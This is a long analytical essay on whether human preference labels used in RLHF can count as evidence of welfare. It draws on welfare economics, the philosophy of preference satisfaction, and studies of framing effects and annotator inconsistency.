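# Whose preferences count as welfare when AI is trained on human preference labels

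## From a preference label to a claim about welfare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use it after a first stage of training, in which a language model learns only to predict how a text continues. Each judgement is recorded as a preference label, which marks one AI response as better than another for the same prompt. Annotators, paid or unpaid, give these labels, while users later receive the assistant's answers and live with their effects. Developers commonly describe the finished system as aligned with human preferences or human values, which makes it easy to treat a high-scoring answer as one that is good for people. But that is a claim about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, and it needs premises that the training procedure does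 not contain.

### How labels train an assistant

Suppose someone asks a model for an opinion on a business plan, and the model generates two responses. Response A praises the plan and suggests small changes. Response B points out that the costs exceed the likely income. An annotator picks one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the method, Lambert explains that developers use such judgements where they have no correct answer to check against, and that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

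Interfaces for collecting preference labels differ. An early Anthropic scale had eight points and no tie, so annotators with no preference still had to favour one response. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties, and OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two completions side by side. Despite these differences, almost everyone then reduces the judgement to a pair of responses, one chosen and one rejected.

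Developers next fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It sets the probability that A beats B equal to the logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

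If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and equal scores give exactly 0.5. To fit the model, the developer starts with the labels and looks for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 labels on this pair favour A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or just under 1.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 fit the labels as well as any other pair one point apart, so the labels don't determine a zero point. A high score therefore indicates only that annotators would tend to pick a response over the alternatives, not that the response did anyone any good.

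In the final stage, the assistant generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. If labellers usually preferred responses that praised business plans, the assistant will learn to praise business plans, including those of users who never labelled anything.

### What has to be true for a score to measure welfare

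Suppose the annotator picked response A. To conclude that A was the better response for her, one has to accept three separate claims:

- She prefers A to B, and the label reports that preference.
- She would still prefer A if the developer had worded the question differently, swapped the two responses or asked her next week.
- Getting the response she prefers makes her better off.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, worked from pages of instructions on ranking responses by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values. If an annotator likes A but marks B because the guidelines put truthfulness first, her label applies the rule correctly but does not report what she prefers.

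The assumption that preferences are stable has a history in economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain axioms. She must be able to rank any two options (completeness), and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C (transitivity). Two further axioms, continuity and independence, govern her choices among gambles. Lambert says that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a single score, but that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing and context, and can become intransitive when the options are complex. Lambert mostly asserts this in the lecture and demonstrates little of it, though experimenters have measured how much labels change with wording, order and interface.

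A preference can be stable and honestly reported but still bad for the person who has it. A founder who consistently prefers praise of her business plan to criticism may lose her savings on it.

### Revealed and normative preference

Welfare economists studied this problem well before anyone trained an AI assistant. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two coincide, which is sometimes harmless, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But the paper argues that behaviour also reflects analytic errors, impulses, inattention and misinformation, and it identifies five circumstances that tend to widen the gap between the two kinds of preference.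 Its evidence comes mostly from American retirement saving.

The most dramatic of these circumstances is passive choice. At four companies that changed the default for their savings plans, 25 to 43 per cent of employees had enrolled six months after hire when they had to opt in, compared with 86 to 96 per cent when they were enrolled unless they opted out. It is hard to believe that the employees' interests changed with the default. Complexity also matters, as participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for each additional ten funds on a plan's menu. The third circumstance is limited personal experience. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee cuts a person's chance of paying it again the next month by a third. Saving for retirement gives people hardly any chances to learn in this way. The fourth circumstance is third-party marketing.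 For example, funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by an order of magnitude, partly because of branding.

The last is intertemporal choice, which Beshears and colleagues illustrate with a small calculation. An investment lowers a person's utility by 4 units and raises it by 6 units one period later. She gives half weight to everything that is not immediate. When she plans ahead, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the investment is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and she decides to make it. When the day arrives, the loss is immediate, so the investment is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and she declines. Her choices reveal opposite preferences about the same investment. Observing more of her behaviour will not settle which preference represents her interests. Beshears and colleagues say that this requires further normative assumptions.

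None of this evidence concerns AI responses, and some of it applies to them better than the rest. Labelling is an active choice, so inertia around a default should matter little. The other circumstances seem to arise in labelling too. An annotator comparing two long answers about tax law faces a complex choice. She judges advice before anyone acts on it and seldom learns how it turned out. A confident or flattering style can influence her much as branding does, and praise for a bad plan is comforting well before the plan does any harm.

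Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue similarly in *Human bias in algorithm design* that designers of algorithms wrongly take users' behaviour to show both what users rationally prefer and what will improve their welfare. An algorithm would infer that people want to save more if it learned from those whose savings come out of future raises, but that they want to save little if it learned from those whose savings reduce their present income. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, these users spent 22 per cent less time on the site than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The paper's extension of this argument to ChatGPT is weaker because it relies on language models repeating errors common in their training text, which is a different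 problem from a misleading preference label.

Beshears and colleagues offer six ways to estimate normative preferences, including making people decide without a default, giving more weight to experienced choosers, and asking people what they think they ought to do. They call none of these ideal, and they would have government withdraw when the methods contradict one another. Developers of a reward model can't withdraw in the same way, because even if they throw out disputed labels, the model will still score both praise and criticism.

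### Preference as welfare and preference as evidence

Even if normative preferences represent a person's interests, we still need an account of what makes something in her interest. On the constitutive view, being well off consists in having one's preferences satisfied. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains that a preference for a state of affairs is satisfied if that state occurs, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction. Hardly anyone now holds that all of a person's preferences count toward her welfare. Fumagalli counts those the person can form on accurate information and considered judgement, and more demanding theorists count only what an idealised version of her would prefer.

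The rival, evidential view is that preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the constitutive view that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested, and even self-interested people may prefer what is worse for them because of a false belief. But they argue that when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, whatever the correct theory of welfare is.

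A defender of the constitutive view can answer the objection about false beliefs by counting only informed preferences. Hausman and McPherson concede, in a passage Fumagalli quotes, that this removes most of the difficulties. It seems to help less with the objection that preferences aren't always self-interested, because a better-informed person may still want things for other people's sake.

Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out three conditions for the evidential view: the chooser has true beliefs about the available alternatives, judges competently what is good for her, and aims at her own good. Someone who drinks a poisoned glass because she has never heard of arsenic fails the belief condition, and an annotator who cannot tell whether response B has the costs right is more like her. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich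 to a starving stranger fails only the aim condition, since she knows that she will stay hungry. An annotator who works through other people's prompts under written guidelines is more like this person, because she isn't choosing for her own good. Her label may at best be evidence of what she thinks would be good for somebody else.

Even where the conditions hold, the argument is incomplete. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence, or at least the best available. Hersch worries that economists can recognise when choices are good evidence only by relying on platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad. Those platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys and other measures equally well, so they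 give no reason to favour preferences when the measures disagree. A developer who takes the evidential view therefore needs a reason to trust labels over other measures, such as asking users a month later whether the advice helped.

Some economists, Fumagalli notes, use "welfare" as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. A developer could similarly avoid making a substantive claim about welfare by saying that a score only predicts labels. This position is coherent, but it gives up any welfare-based reason for training towards higher scores. Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that, in public policy, there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

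### How seldom anyone argues for the link

Much of the research that depends on a link between preference and welfare does not defend that link. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue this about research on recommender systems, the software that selects videos, posts and products for users. Such systems are usually said to estimate users' preferences and then recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck observe that this account justifies the systems on welfare grounds, using preference satisfaction as the criterion, and call it "severely undertheorized". They say most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare and refers vaguely to economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. One exception is *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which defines a user's welfare through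 net utility and proposes that a recommender withhold a recommendation, or suggest something safer, when an outing may well leave the user worse off.

Recommender systems learn largely from what people click, watch and buy, whereas developers of AI assistants ask annotators directly which response is better. Annotators may reflect more when they answer than people do when they click, but an annotator who calls a response better may not mean that it is better for them personally.

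Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies the idea that preferences adequately represent human values as a dominant assumption in the field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how common this assumption is. They started with four influential papers on training from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two team members coded each paper. The team found that 79 per cent neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent rely, openly or implicitly, on maximising utility.

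These figures describe what papers say about values, which are not the same thing as welfare. Every paper in the sample cites work on preference training, so a high share of preference-based papers partly results from how the sample was chosen. Coders agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low at 0.22. Still, a literature that mostly leaves "values" undefined probably hasn't settled the narrower question of which preferences make a person better off.

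Some developers have made narrower claims. Smart and colleagues quote the InstructGPT paper, in which OpenAI's researchers wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. This identifies whose labels were used, but a single annotator's labels can also conflict. She may choose praise over criticism when she compares two responses side by side, but criticism over praise when asked which she would want to have read before signing a lease. Both labels enter the training data in the same form, and we can't decide which should count in judging her welfare just by knowing that both are hers.

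## What counts as a framing or context effect

An annotator who picks praise in one comparison and criticism in another has contradicted herself only if she was answering the same question both times. Mentioning the lease may have reminded her that money was at stake, in which case she gave sensible answers to two different questions. Or it may have swayed her without giving her a reason to change her mind. Researchers call only the second case a framing effect, so anyone looking for framing effects in preference labels must first decide which features of a choice give people a reason to choose differently.

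### Choices with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice problem as a pair. A is the set of alternatives, and f is the frame: observable information that is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but affects choice all the same. A function c gives the option that the person picks from each pair. A framing effect occurs when the alternatives stay the same and the pick changes with the frame:

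c(A, f) ≠ c(A, g)

Examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot, the option that an online shop marks as the default, and the time a person has to decide. A preference label normally compares two responses, and the frame might be which one appears on the left.

Leaving the frame f out of the record can mislead an observer. Suppose a hurried annotator accepts the first response that seems good enough. She values the praising response at 7 and the critical one at 9, and accepts anything above 5, so she picks whichever she reads first. Someone who saw only her picks would conclude that she was indifferent, even though the critical response is better by her own standard. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a planner who controlled the order would want to put the better options first. They also give an example in which advertising alone can make a person choose any option in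 the set, so her choices carry no information without a record of the advertising.

### Four classic effects

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They told one group of 152 that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first programme.

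Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment did not show any individual student choosing inconsistently. But the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points from one wording to the other. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Description effects can arise when an annotator labels two responses. A developer can ask the annotator to pick the better response or to reject the worse one, and these requests are logically equivalent. Differences in wording between the responses themselves are not description effects. If one response gives a patient's chance of survival and the other gives the chance of death, the annotator is choosing between two texts, and a user will have to read one of them. The wording is then part of the options, even though the medical facts are the same.

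**Menu.** Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices such as one between a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and another at $2.60 with a rating of 70. The researchers then added a decoy, for example a third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the decoy because it is better and costs the same, but the second doesn't because it costs more. Almost nobody chose the decoys, but across six types of product, adding one raised the dominating option's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. This violates regularity, the assumption that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one of the existing ones.

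The evidence about individuals is weaker. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the favoured option's share was 53 per cent, down from 56 per cent. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers. They also expected dominance to matter less when options have more than two attributes, because people would find it harder to notice. That would apply to two long responses about tax law, which differ in far more than two ways.

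A decoy effect needs a third option, so it can arise when an annotator ranks four responses together but not when she sees only one pair. If the developer then splits her ranking into pairs, each label looks like a judgement about only two responses, although the other two may have influenced it.

**Response mode.** A decade earlier, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people rank gambles differently when they choose between them than when they price them. One gamble offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. The researchers asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between gambles in pairs like this one, and about an hour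 later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. In every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble, 127 of the students set a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas people who choose between gambles have no such starting point.

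Here the same person gave both answers, so the conflict lies within individuals. The money was imaginary, but the effect also appeared, though smaller, among 14 students who played the gambles for cash. When they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot a little over half the time. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the two researchers later repeated the finding in Las Vegas.

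Response mode can't make the labels conflict with one another if every annotator picks one of two responses, because the mode never varies. It can when a developer combines these choices with scores out of ten. An annotator might give a thorough response a higher score than a shorter one when she rates each separately, but pick the shorter one when she has to choose between them.

**Joint and separate evaluation.** Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the response mode fixed and varied how many options people saw. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. On average, students who saw both would pay $19 for A and $27 for B, while those who saw only one would pay $24 for A and $20 for B.

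Hsee argues that the reversal happens because some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they can compare it with another, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. The difference between the prices given by people who saw only one dictionary was statistically weak (p = .1), though the overall reversal was clear. A second experiment, on job candidates, gives firmer evidence for the separate judgements. Students who saw only one candidate offered a significantly higher salary if that candidate was the one with better grades, while students who saw both leaned towards the one who had written more programs in the language the job required.

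### Labels compare, users usually don't

Annotators who give pairwise labels always evaluate two responses jointly, whereas a user usually receives one response and judges it alone. Randomising the order of the responses or rewording the question does not remove this difference. Annotators could agree with one another on every pair, and give the same labels when asked again, yet still favour responses that users would value less if they saw each one alone.

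Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that such a mismatch is common because people often choose by comparing options and then live with only one of them. They asked students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Students who compared several possible sales figures predicted that their happiness on a nine-point scale would be 3.34 if 80 people bought the book, 6.26 if 160 did and 8.54 if 240 did. Other students considered only one figure each, and their average ratings for the same three outcomes all fell between 7.14 and 7.86. Comparing the figures thus magnified differences that hardly mattered to students who saw only one. Hsee and Zhang expect this effect mostly for differences of degree, since a difference in kind, such as that between having no readers and having some, should matter to people even without a comparison.

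If the same holds for AI responses, an annotator will give too much weight to a fourth example or a slightly warmer tone, which a user would never notice if they were missing. She is less likely to exaggerate the difference between an answer that works and one that fails. However, the poem experiment used imagined outcomes, and happiness is only one account of what makes someone better off.

Separate evaluation is not always the right standard either, because seeing options together can reveal what people miss when they see only one. Hsee (1998) found that when each person saw only one dinnerware set, people valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. The comparison seems to correct an error, since the owner of the larger set can throw the broken pieces away. Similarly,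 a user who reads a single answer about her lease may be satisfied with it even if it omits a clause that would let her end the lease early. An annotator who also sees a response that mentions the clause will notice the omission.

### What makes a frame irrelevant

Salant and Rubinstein warn that some information that looks like a frame is actually relevant to the choice. In their example, a matchmaker chooses a man for a particular woman, and the best match may change with the woman even if the set of men stays the same. Similarly, telling an annotator to "choose for a beginner" rather than "choose for a tax lawyer" can change which of the same two responses is better.

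The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who would like a piece of fruit but won't take the last one. If the bowl holds a single apple, he takes nothing. If someone adds a second apple, he takes one. An observer who recorded only the options and the choices would find the same violation of regularity as in the decoy experiment, since adding an option made the guest more likely to take an apple. But the guest has a good reason, since taking the last apple would be rude. Huber and colleagues mention similar cases, such as a woman in a small town who will not buy a hat if the shop has another just like it. They set these cases apart from their own results because the shopper follows a rule about which hats are worth having, and to do this they had to judge which reasons count.

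One way to treat the choices of Sen's guest as consistent is to count taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome develops this idea with a traveller called Maurice. Mountains frighten Maurice, so he prefers Rome to mountaineering. Sightseeing bores him, so he prefers staying at home to Rome. But he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying at home instead of mountaineering counts as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome.

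Logically, we could divide outcomes this way whenever someone seems inconsistent. Suppose an annotator always picks the response on the left. At first she prefers praise-on-the-left to criticism-on-the-right. After the responses switch sides, she prefers criticism-on-the-left to praise-on-the-right. These are four different outcomes, and she has ranked none of them both above and below another. More generally, if each option x becomes a pair (x, f), where f is the frame, choices made in different frames never concern the same options, so they can't conflict. A test of consistency across frames would then be worthless, because every possible set of labels would pass it.

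To avoid this danger, Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest has a reason to avoid rudeness, but the annotator has no reason to prefer an option because of its position on a screen. This seems to be the right limit, but we need a view about what people have reason to prefer before we can apply it, so calling something a mere frame is a normative judgement. The same is true of Salant and Rubinstein's definition, under which a frame is irrelevant in a *rational* assessment.

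Some judgements that a difference is merely one of framing are uncontroversial. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices between gambles, presented together, and 73 per cent picked a pair that combined to give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Another available pair offered the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When the researchers showed the combined amounts to a separate group of 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. It is hard to think of a reason to want a smaller gain and a bigger loss, so presenting the choices separately was a mere frame if anything is. It seems just as safe to treat an answer's position on the left or right of a labelling screen as a mere frame.

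Seeing two responses side by side is harder to classify. The second response may make a trivial difference in tone seem important, or it may reveal a serious omission in the first. Only the omission tells the annotator something about the quality of the answer. A developer who treated side-by-side presentation as irrelevant would be right about some labels and wrong about others, even within the same dataset.

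A frame may also affect a person's welfare directly. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, argue that frames matter for welfare even though people cannot control them at the moment of choice. This plausibly applies to an AI assistant's answers. A patient may find a prognosis easier to live with when it is given as her chance of survival rather than her chance of death, even though each figure can be worked out from the other.

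### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

If a person's choice changes with a feature we agree is a mere frame, she may have had a preference all along that one of the frames distorted, or she may have had none before someone asked. A constructed preference is one she forms while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no preference even while she gives it. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many survey respondents changed their answers to the same policy questions over the years almost as if at random.

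Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers look much more like people constructing preferences. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the safer bet but later reversed themselves by pricing the other bet higher, their ratings averaged 3.10. When they chose the safer bet and didn't reverse, the average was 3.06, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. One student in the cash experiment chose the safer of two bets all three times, yet priced it at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. He would be unlikely to contradict himself so consistently if he had no preference. In a transcribed interview, he said at first that he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

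Steady answers are not conclusive evidence of a preference, because an annotator who has no view and always clicks on the left will also produce a regular pattern. To tell her apart from someone with a preference, a developer could repeat the comparison in the same frame and then swap the responses' positions. If she picks the left-hand response in every pair, whatever the responses contain, her labels probably reflect a habit. If she repeats her answer within each wording of the question but changes it between wordings, she is more likely to be constructing a preference from the content. Erratic answers within a single frame suggest a non-attitude, although fatigue or a close call between two good responses would look similar.

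The difference between a constructed preference and a non-attitude matters for welfare because a constructed preference may still rest on good reasons. An annotator who had never thought about how blunt she wants criticism to be can read two responses, notice that one would help her fix her business plan, and prefer it for that reason. Her new preference is some evidence of what is good for her. A non-attitude provides no such evidence, but a labelling scale without a tie option records both in the same form.

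## Framing and context effects measured in preference labels

Researchers can't detect framing effects in most preference datasets, because each annotator labels a given pair of responses only once. To detect them, researchers need to have the same pairs labeled again, by the same annotators or a comparable group, with only the framing changed. They also need to know how often labels change when the framing stays the same.

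Suppose an annotator picks response A over response B with probability p each time, whatever the frame. If her answers are independent, two of them will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.8 this is 0.32, so she will contradict herself on almost a third of repeated comparisons even though framing has no effect on her. Now suppose that a new wording of the question lowers p to 0.4. One answer under each wording will conflict with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A researcher who only counted conflicts would find many in both cases, but the frame changed what the annotator tends to pick only in the second. A developer can average out random conflicts by buying more labels, but more labels under the new wording will still favor response B.

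### The same exchange rated again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for annotators who had scored the same or similar material more than once. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a hundred-point scale. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the assistant greeted the user and offered to help. In another case, an annotator gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache, a container that people hide for others to find.

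It is harder to tell how common such cases are. The researchers call two scores inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. In their main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9 per cent), but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 were (54.9 per cent). The paper does not reconcile the two counts. In the robustness check, the rate was also about the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0 per cent) as for identical ones (54.8 per cent). I would expect people to score less similar material less consistently, so the measure is probably picking up something besides inconsistency.

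One possible explanation for the inconsistent scores is that the responses differed. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. An annotator doesn't contradict herself by giving different scores to two different answers to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores and don't report how many exact repeats received matching scores.

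The researchers then sorted the cases by probable cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as failures to do the task properly, such as giving 47 and later 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question. They attributed the last case to a real but unsettled view. They relied mainly on the content, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, but that a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one annotator scored 87 and 54, can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. The coding rules made this almost automatic because they asked whether a preference about the content was plausible, so the result can't confirm that the categories are real.

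Even identical exchanges may not have presented the same choice, because the filter did not match what came earlier in the conversation. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same exchange, in which a user thanks the assistant for its helpful advice and the assistant says the user is welcome. Both scores might make sense if the advice had been good in one conversation and bad in the other.

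### The same request in different words

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The annotators rated users' requests rather than comparing responses, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about preference labels. An annotator can also rate a request as harmful when it has nothing to do with her own welfare.

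Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find seven pairs of prompts with similar text, and one researcher judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words. In 281 cases, the same annotator rated both prompts in one of these three pairs. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5 per cent, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other.

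The three pairs produced quite different results:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. Large gaps were almost as common for the app pair, but the annotators who rated the first version higher balanced those who rated the second higher. Chance would produce that pattern, although it could also arise if each wording alarmed different people. To tell which, we would need to know how much annotators' ratings vary when they rate an identical prompt twice, and no PluriHarms annotator did that. The Goldman Sachs pair can't supply this baseline because nearly everyone rated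 both prompts close to zero, which left little room for ratings to differ.

The equivalence of the paired prompts is also open to dispute. One version of the app question asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. The study's researcher treated this as a difference of wording, but in a pair about self-injury treated the user's stated wish to avoid the risks as a real difference that should make the request less harmful. Both decisions may be defensible, but they depend on a view about which words give an annotator a reason to change her rating. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could argue that any difference in wording is meaningful, and say that independent checks would strengthen the analysis.

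They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not the other. About 13 per cent of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because at least one pair's average must have moved by 17.7 points or more even though 13 of the 15 participants moved by less than 15. The researchers say they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment, and it adds little evidence.

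### Changing the display and the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment that randomly assigned people to frames, using a simple game in which a van crosses a grid to reach a destination. They taught everyone the same rules and points, so they knew what participants were supposed to aim for. They then asked participants to label pairs of short paths and tested whether the display, prior training or the wording of the question changed the labels.

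One natural way to compare paths in such a game is to add up the points earned so far, which the researchers call partial return. Another is to count the points the driver's decisions have lost compared with the best possible play, which they call regret. The two measures can favour different paths. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin is worth 1, the destination is worth 50, and the van starts five moves away. The first path uses three moves to collect two coins and ends six moves from the destination. Its score so far is −3 + 2 = −1, and the best final score it can still reach is −1 − 6 + 50 = 43. The second path heads straight for the destination for three moves and ends two moves away. Its score so far is −3, but it can still reach −3 − 2 + 50 = 45. The first path therefore has the better partial return, but the second has less regret.

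In the display experiment, 39 participants saw the points each path had earned. Another 43 saw the best final score still possible and the points lost by poor decisions, and a control group of 42 saw only the paths. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. Both groups that saw numbers gave labels that followed the displayed measure more closely than the control group's labels did (p < 0.01).

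On pairs like the one above, the two displays push labels in opposite directions even though the rules and the aim of the game are the same, so the displays must do more than give people helpful information that saves them some arithmetic. If the aim is to finish with the highest score, showing the points earned so far would draw attention to the worse path.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues next trained two groups of ten people to calculate and use one measure, with feedback on practice pairs. Both groups' labels then matched the measure they had learned more closely than the control group's labels did (p < 0.01). The researchers had also changed the question to match the training, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far, so this result can't separate the effects of training and wording.

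Afterwards, the participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 among those trained to look at the best possible final score and 4.2 among those trained to look at the score so far. The second group had evidently given many labels under a rule they only partly accepted. In a dataset, their labels would look the same as labels from people who fully agreed with the rule. An annotator's label may similarly follow the developer's guidelines rather than her own preference.

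When the researchers changed only the wording, the effects were much smaller. Three groups of nine people answered one of these questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Compared with the first question, the second shifted labels slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05), and the third shifted them slightly, but not significantly, towards lower regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, groups of ten people answered similar questions. The researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", intending to move labels towards a measure that combined points earned with the prospects at the end of the path. The question did not significantly move labels towards that measure, but it did move them towards lower regret. With groups this small and several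 comparisons, a few results just below the usual threshold are weak evidence that wording matters.

Even a larger effect would not necessarily have been a framing effect, since the second and third questions are about different things. This becomes a problem when a developer collects labels under both questions and records them all as preferences.

We should also be careful about extending the results from game paths to AI responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the ways of judging paths that they compare mostly coincide when an assistant gives a single response, but differ when it carries out a task in many steps. The researchers also set the participants' goal, so they could check whether reward functions learned from the labels led to good play. In most of their comparisons, steering the labels towards the measure that the learning algorithm assumed improved the learned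 function. A developer who asks which of two comments on a business plan is better cannot make that check, because there is no known score to compare with.

### Ratings, rankings and position

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers reversed their preferences when they switched from choosing between bets to pricing them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), an early study of AI feedback, found a similar inconsistency between rating responses individually and ranking them against each other. The preference implied by the ratings disagreed with the ranking in 58 per cent of comparisons by human annotators and 59.4 per cent of those by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

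The 58 per cent disagreement between ratings and rankings can include cases where nobody reversed a preference. An annotator can give two responses the same rating and then pick the slightly better one when she has to rank them, which counts as disagreement even though she has not contradicted herself. If different people supplied the ratings and the rankings, some of the disagreement also comes from differences between people. Of the studies discussed here, this one is closest to ordinary preference labelling, because it concerns AI responses and a method that developers use. But we need to separate these sources of disagreement before we can treat the 58 per cent as a measure of framing.

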